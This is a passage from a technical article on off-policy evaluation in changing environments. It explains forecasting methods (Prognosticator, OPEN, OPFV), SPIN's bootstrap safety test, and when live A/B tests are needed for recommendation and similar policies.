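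Extrapolation also amplifies noise. Chandak and colleagues proved that the basic version of their forecast is unbiased if the environment is stationary and the estimates are independent. Even then, when the forecast fits a straight line to a long series, its typical chance error is about twice that of the standard average.

The researchers tested Prognosticator in three simulations: insulin treatment for diabetes, product recommendation and steering toward a moving goal. They compared it with one method that learned only from the newest data and another that learned from all past data. This is closer to the comparison missing in 2017, although they scored the policies each method found, not the accuracy of its forecasts. In the recommendation and steering tasks, both rivals' performance declined quickly as the environment changed faster, while Prognosticator's declined less. In the diabetes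 simulation, its basic version did no better than the method that learned from all past data, because the importance weights were too noisy. A version that emphasized the most relevant episodes did well.

Prognosticator also averages its forecasts over the next several episodes, which suits a company that will keep a policy for a while. But it assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the noise in one period is unrelated to the noise in the next. A market with sudden jumps violates the first assumption, and Chandak and colleagues suggested ARIMA as a possible way to relax the second.

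Noisy estimates also cause a problem for ARIMA. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) analyzes it for simple autoregression. If a forecaster regresses each estimate on the previous one, noise pulls the coefficient toward zero, just as it shrinks the autocorrelation, and more data doesn't correct this. The forecasts then return to the mean too soon. An ARIMA model with a moving average term can allow for such noise, provided the software includes that term.

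The 2023 method, OPEN, uses earlier estimates to filter out noise before fitting the autoregression. Its main purpose is to handle changes that the policy itself causes, but it also beat Prognosticator at predicting performance over several future episodes in a diabetes simulation without such changes. Chandak and colleagues attributed this to Prognosticator's sensitivity to the number of sine and cosine terms, and found that autoregression extrapolates better. That supports the 2017 choice of a model based on the series' own past, as long as the model deals with the noise.

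### Reusing similar dates: OPFV

A fitted trend is a poor guide to December if December resembles last December more than it resembles November. Averages of recent data have the same weakness, and Shimizu and colleagues noted that they can be badly biased for distant dates. Their own estimator, the Off-Policy Estimator for the Future Value (OPFV), looks for past records that share a feature with the target date, such as the weekday, the season or whether it is a holiday. Seasonal ARIMA models use repetition too, but only in the totals for each period. OPFV works with the individual records:

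V̂(t′) = (1/n) Σᵢ { [1(φ(tᵢ) = φ(t′)) / p(φ(t′))] × [πₑ(aᵢ|sᵢ, t′) / π_b(aᵢ|sᵢ, tᵢ)] × (rᵢ − f̂(sᵢ, tᵢ, aᵢ)) + Σₐ πₑ(a|sᵢ, t′) f̂(sᵢ, t′, a) }

Here t′ is the target date, n is now the number of records, and φ(t) is the chosen feature of a date. The first bracket is 1/p for records that share the target date's feature and zero for the rest, where p is the proportion of records that share it. If the target is a Saturday and a seventh of the visits were on Saturdays, each Saturday visit gets a weight of 7. The second bracket is the usual importance weight. The function f̂ is a model of the expected reward. The formula corrects this model as the doubly robust estimators do, but uses only its errors on similar past dates. If the model predicts 0.035 orders per visit for next Saturday but was 0.002 too low on past Saturdays, the forecast is 0.037.

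OPFV is unbiased if the model correctly predicts how rewards differ between dates with the same feature. If December sales have fallen by a tenth since last year for reasons unrelated to the season, OPFV will predict last December's level unless the reward model has captured the decline. A finer feature reduces this bias but leaves fewer records. Matching on weekday keeps about a seventh of the log, while matching on weekday and hour keeps about 1 record in 168. Shimizu and colleagues therefore choose the feature by estimating the bias and variance each candidate would produce. The log must also include dates that share the forecast date's feature, so a forecast for December needs records from an earlier December.

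In their synthetic test, the researchers divided the year into eight seasons that affected rewards in the same way each year. They generated 1,000 records for the first year and used them to predict a policy's performance in each season of the second. OPFV's predictions followed the rises and falls throughout, while Prognosticator's were sometimes far off, especially in the first two seasons. Giving Prognosticator the season labels closed about half the gap in mean squared error, so much of OPFV's advantage came from knowing about the seasons. The test also favored OPFV because the seasonal effects repeated. When those effects contributed a fifth or less of the reward function, all the methods performed about equally.

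The test on real data used KuaiRec, records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Shimizu and colleagues learned policies for recommending 100 videos from a month of records in July and early August 2020, then estimated how well these policies would have done over the following month. The reward was viewing time divided by the length of the video. OPFV's policies averaged 1.67 and Prognosticator's 1.39, with standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.59 over ten runs. The 0.28 gap is about one standard error if the runs are independent. These values are off-policy estimates, averaged over three estimators. OPFV scored higher on all three, but they used the same policies and the same test records, so their agreement adds little evidence.

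Comparisons with methods that ignored time give mixed evidence for trend forecasting. A regression model that predicted rewards without using the date reached 1.48, slightly above Prognosticator. Importance sampling without a forecast, which is closer to Prognosticator in design, reached only 1.02.

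## Deciding whether a forecast is safe to act on

The 2017 method returns a single number for the next period, with no margin of error and no theorem bounding its error. Suppose it forecasts 0.022 orders per visit for a new policy and 0.020 for the current one. The company should switch if each forecast is reliable to within 0.0005, but if either could easily be off by 0.004, it has learned almost nothing about which policy to run.

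Forecasting software usually gives an interval with an ARIMA forecast. That interval is a range for the next performance estimate, including the noise from reweighting, not for the policy's true performance. The usual interval also assumes that the errors are normally distributed with constant variance and that the model is correctly chosen.

### Why textbook intervals fail

A textbook confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of an estimate. The standard error is calculated from the spread of the data, so the interval is reliable only if the sample shows roughly how large the values can get.

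Importance-weighted estimates often fail to meet this condition. In the earlier example, only one customer in 1,024 had the visit sequence weighted about 110, so a log of 500 customers has a 61% chance of containing no such customer. In that case, the estimate leaves out a group that would make up 11% of customers under the new policy, and the standard error is calculated without the largest values. Usually, the estimate is too low and its interval too narrow. Less often, the log contains two or three such customers and the estimate is far too high.

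Averaging over many customers in each period reduces this skew, but slowly. The noise also differs between periods, because when a company retrains its policy, the old policy will have resembled the new one on some days but not others. The standard t-interval assumes equal noise in every period.

### SPIN: an interval for the forecast

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) presents a safety test that uses forecasts with intervals. Thomas and Theocharous were co-authors, but Ghavamzadeh was not. The method, SPIN, estimates a policy's performance in each past episode and fits a curve through the estimates, as Prognosticator does. It then keeps or flips the sign of each error around the curve with equal probability, adds these errors back to the curve and fits a new curve. Each round of this procedure, known as the wild bootstrap, produces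 a record that might have occurred with different noise, and a forecast from that record.

In the earlier example, the five estimates were 0.036, 0.034, 0.032, 0.030 and 0.033. The fitted line falls by 0.001 a day and predicts 0.030 for the sixth day. The errors around it are 0.001, 0, −0.001, −0.002 and 0.002. Reversing the sign of only the last error changes the fifth estimate to 0.029, and a line refitted to the changed data predicts 0.0268. Over all 32 combinations of signs, the forecasts range from 0.0268 to 0.0332. Five points are far too few for a trustworthy interval, but 100 points have more than 10³⁰ combinations, from which the software draws a random sample.

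For the final test, SPIN measures how far each new forecast lies from the original in units of its own standard error:

t* = (ρ̂* − ρ̂) / ŝ*

Here ρ̂ is the original forecast and ŝ is its standard error, while ρ̂* and ŝ* are the forecast and standard error from one round. The percentiles of t* replace those of the textbook t-distribution, so a 95% interval runs from ρ̂ − ŝt*₀.₉₇₅ to ρ̂ − ŝt*₀.₀₂₅.

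Because each error keeps its size and date, a noisy day stays noisy in every round. Other bootstraps shuffle errors between days, which assumes every day is equally noisy, or resample blocks of the series, which assumes nothing changes over time. However, the random signs make the simulated noise symmetric, so the interval extends equally far in both directions even if the real errors are skewed. Resampling also cannot make up for rare customers who are missing from the log.

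The current policy's future performance is also unknown, so SPIN forecasts both policies. It switches only if the new policy's lower bound exceeds the current policy's upper bound. For a 5% failure target, each bound may fail 2.5% of the time, which keeps the chance that at least one fails to 5% or less. This rule is stricter than a direct 5% test of the difference. If the two forecasts had independent errors of equal size, the new policy would need a lead about 1.7 times as large.

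### Separate data for choosing and testing

A company usually compares several candidate policies. Suppose it tests 100 policies that are all no better than the current one, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking better by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. This is the multiple-comparison problem, and it gets worse when an algorithm searches a continuous range of policies. The winner is likely to be a policy that happened to fit the noise in the log, and testing it on the same log would count that luck again as evidence.

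SPIN therefore splits the records in two, as the 2015 algorithm by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh does. It uses one part to find a candidate, the policy with the highest lower bound, and the other part to test it. In later rounds, SPIN keeps the old test data and adds new records to it, which narrows the intervals but brings back a little of the problem.

### Slow change and false confidence

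Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with that 2015 algorithm, which tests policies by their average past performance. In their simulated recommender system, the reward for each product rose and fell seasonally. An algorithm failed if it adopted a policy that then did worse than the original one, and the target was a failure rate of at most 5%.

| Failure rate | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
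|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test assuming no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The last row shows the risk of acting on a forecast alone. That version allowed for change but adopted its best candidate without testing it, and it made things worse more than a third of the time whenever the environment changed.

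The older test did worst when rewards changed most slowly. Fast swings in reward make the past estimates vary so much that the interval is wide, few candidates pass, and the company keeps its original policy. With slow change, the interval is narrow but surrounds an outdated average, so bad candidates pass.

SPIN also found better policies than the older algorithm when rewards changed. When they changed most slowly, its average improvement was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the older algorithm. When rewards stayed the same, the older algorithm improved more, 0.85 against 0.62, because SPIN uses some of its data to estimate a trend even when there is none.

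### What SPIN assumes

SPIN's failure rates slightly exceeded the target at the two faster speeds. Its interval is guaranteed to have the stated coverage only as the number of episodes approaches infinity. The proof also assumes that the chosen curves fit the trend and that the noise in one episode is unrelated to the noise in the next. In a diabetes simulation where the curves did not exactly fit the trend, SPIN's failure rate still stayed near 5%. Daily sales probably violate the noise assumption. Chandak and colleagues suggested handling this with ARIMA models, which have their own versions of the wild bootstrap.

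The smoothness condition applies to the policy's performance, because gradual change in customer behavior doesn't guarantee gradual change in results. The researchers proved that performance changes between consecutive episodes by at most

γR_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

R_max is the largest possible reward, ε_P limits the total change in the probabilities of the next states, and ε_R limits the change in expected rewards. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and unchanged rewards, an ε_P of 0.001 allows the return to change by up to 9.9, out of a maximum of 100. For single visits, γ is effectively zero and the bound is just ε_R, so this problem mainly affects policies that a company judges over long customer histories.

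Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proposed another way to obtain an interval in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*. They argued that existing estimators that reuse old data can be too biased to give a valid interval, and built a version of the doubly robust estimator that uses old data through a regression without adding a large bias. Its intervals were tight and valid in several simulated recommendation tasks, but the theory again applies to large samples.

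### When the new policy changes the environment

SPIN assumes that the company's own actions don't affect how the environment changes. The 2017 definition of performance allows for such effects, but the forecast doesn't account for them because it relies on estimates of how the new policy would have performed on each past day in a market that the old policy had shaped.

In their paper on OPEN, Chandak and colleagues illustrated the problem with a robot that gets a reward of 8 a day for walking or 10 for running. Running wears out its motors, which lowers the next day's reward for both. Suppose each day of running lowers both rewards by 1%, and the robot has almost always walked. The estimates for running, and therefore the forecast, are then nearly constant at 10. But once the robot starts running every day, its daily reward falls below 8 on the 24th day, and by the 48th its total reward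 is lower than if it had walked every day. If its operators blame the decline on outside causes, they will have it keep running, since running still gives a higher reward than walking on any single day.

Similarly, a policy that offers a discount at every visit might bring extra orders for a month while customers learn never to pay full price. The 2017 simulation could not have revealed this problem, because the wear on its mountain car depended only on the number of episodes, not on the policy's actions.

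OPEN, whose authors included Thomas and Brunskill but not Ghavamzadeh, corrects for this with a second reweighting. The usual reweighting estimates what the new policy would have earned on each day. The second multiplies the estimate for day i + 1 by the importance weight of the actions on day i, because those actions helped determine the conditions on day i + 1.

Suppose the robot ran on 20% of past days and the new policy would make it run on 80%. A day that follows a run gets an extra weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a day that follows a walk gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each run lowers earning power by 1%, so in the past data it fell by an average of 0.2% a day. After reweighting, the average is 0.2 × 4 × 1% = 0.8%, which is the decline the new policy would cause. OPEN then fits an autoregression to these corrected changes and uses it to predict future episodes.

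The method allows performance to change but requires the way it changes to stay the same. If running the policy lowers performance by 1% this year, it must also lower it by 1% next year. Past performance must also contain enough information to predict future performance.

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the diabetes simulation, the robot, a mountain car that wore out faster when driven harder, and an air ambulance simulation that combined outside changes with wear from use. OPEN generally predicted future performance better than both Prognosticator, which handles only outside changes, and a method that assumed no change. Its errors were sometimes still large when change was fast, because the extra weights added noise.

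That noise would be a much bigger problem for a website. If the whole market responds to everything the company showed on a given day, the weight for that day is the product of the weights for all its visits. With 1,000 visits split evenly between weights of 1.6 and 0.4, the product is about 10⁻⁹⁷. OPEN is better suited to one robot, or perhaps one customer followed over many episodes, than to a market that reacts as a whole. OPEN also gives no interval, and its authors wrote that using it unchanged where safety is critical would be "irresponsible". To get an interval, the company would have to use SPIN, which, unlike OPEN, ignores the policy's own effects.

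### When a live test is needed

In a live test, the company uses the new policy for a random share of visitors and the old policy for the rest. On the site described earlier, where a bad switch would lose 400 orders a day, a test on 5% of visits would lose 20 a day. After a week, the typical chance error in the new policy's rate would be about 0.0005, a quarter of the true difference of 0.002.

Sudden jumps in performance are one reason to compare policies in a live test. SPIN's guarantee doesn't cover them, and the OPEN paper describes a motor that wears out with no visible effect until it breaks down, so its past performance can't be used to predict the breakdown. If press coverage changes demand during a live test, it affects both groups, so the comparison remains fair. The test still can't predict the next jump, and a short test may end before customers have adapted to the new policy.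 If the policy affects the whole market, even a long test on 5% of visitors will miss most of that effect.

Missing action probabilities are another reason. Chandak and colleagues warned that estimating them from the data can bias the results and make failures more frequent. Large advertising systems may not have usable probabilities, because auctions, targeting and business rules all influence which ad appears after the ranking model chooses one.

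Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, developed an alternative at Meta that replays each candidate policy on past visits and predicts the clicks with a model. To make this model accurate for the ads the candidates would show, they train a classifier to predict which policy produced each pairing of a user and an ad. If the classifier gives a logged pairing a probability of 0.6 for the candidate and 0.2 for the old policy, the pairing gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 for that candidate.

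The classifier also identifies pairings that the old policy rarely or never produced. Malmir and colleagues use the share of each candidate's traffic made up of these pairings to decide between offline evaluation and a live test. They proved that, with unlimited data and a model that is accurate for all other pairings, choosing the wrong candidate lowers the click probability by at most twice the largest of these shares. A company can trust the offline choice if it can tolerate a loss of that size.

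The share is more useful as a warning sign than as a strict limit, because following the rule literally would mean testing almost everything live. To keep the possible loss below 0.002, the share would have to be at most 0.1%. In the researchers' simulation, it averaged 12% even where the policies overlapped most, which meant a possible loss of 0.24 under the rule. Yet with their best estimators, the researchers chose the right candidate at least 99% of the time in those conditions, and 90% of the time when the share averaged 43%.

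On Meta's production data, the candidates were too similar to rank reliably. The most accurate estimators were off by about 2% on average, while the two best candidates differed by 0.15% by one estimate. Their order reversed in 24 of 50 random subsamples, and the researchers recommended a live test.

A narrow confidence interval doesn't make a forecast safe to act on, because the interval can miss the true value. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, evaluated a policy on click records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN. An estimator that relied entirely on a reward model gave a 95% interval of 0.00438 to 0.00474, which excluded the policy's recorded click rate of 0.00420. Importance-weighted estimators gave intervals that included the recorded rate but were about 20 times as wide. The recorded rate is based on only about 40 clicks, so this miss could be chance.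 But the reward-model estimator also missed on a forest-classification data set whose labels gave the true value exactly. Its interval was 0.679 to 0.688, and the true value was 0.729.

The model-based interval is narrow because it measures how much the predictions vary between samples and ignores any error they share. The wide intervals reflect the uncertainty better, but on ZOZOTOWN they spanned about 0.008, nearly twice the click rate. That is too wide to separate realistic candidates. Lee and colleagues, who work at the services marketplace Thumbtack, therefore use offline checks to reject candidates and treat a pass only as permission for a live test.

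Their experience also shows that the test must measure the right outcome. In their push-notification system, the messages that scored best on a same-day signal led to the fewest purchases or bookings over 30 days, although with only five messages the evidence is weak. A test that measures the slower outcome must run at least as long as that outcome takes to observe, however many visitors it includes.

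Even after a successful test, the company needs some random variation in what it shows. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, calculated how much sampling it takes to know the current effect of every option as conditions drift. Old observations go out of date, so the company must keep sampling every option, even if one is always the best. When conditions never change, halving the width of the intervals around the estimated effects takes about four times as many of these observations. Under steady drift, it takes about eight times as many, because the company must also refresh them twice as often. If the company shows only the promotion that seems best, it avoids this extra sampling, but its next log will contain no evidence about whether another promotion has become better.
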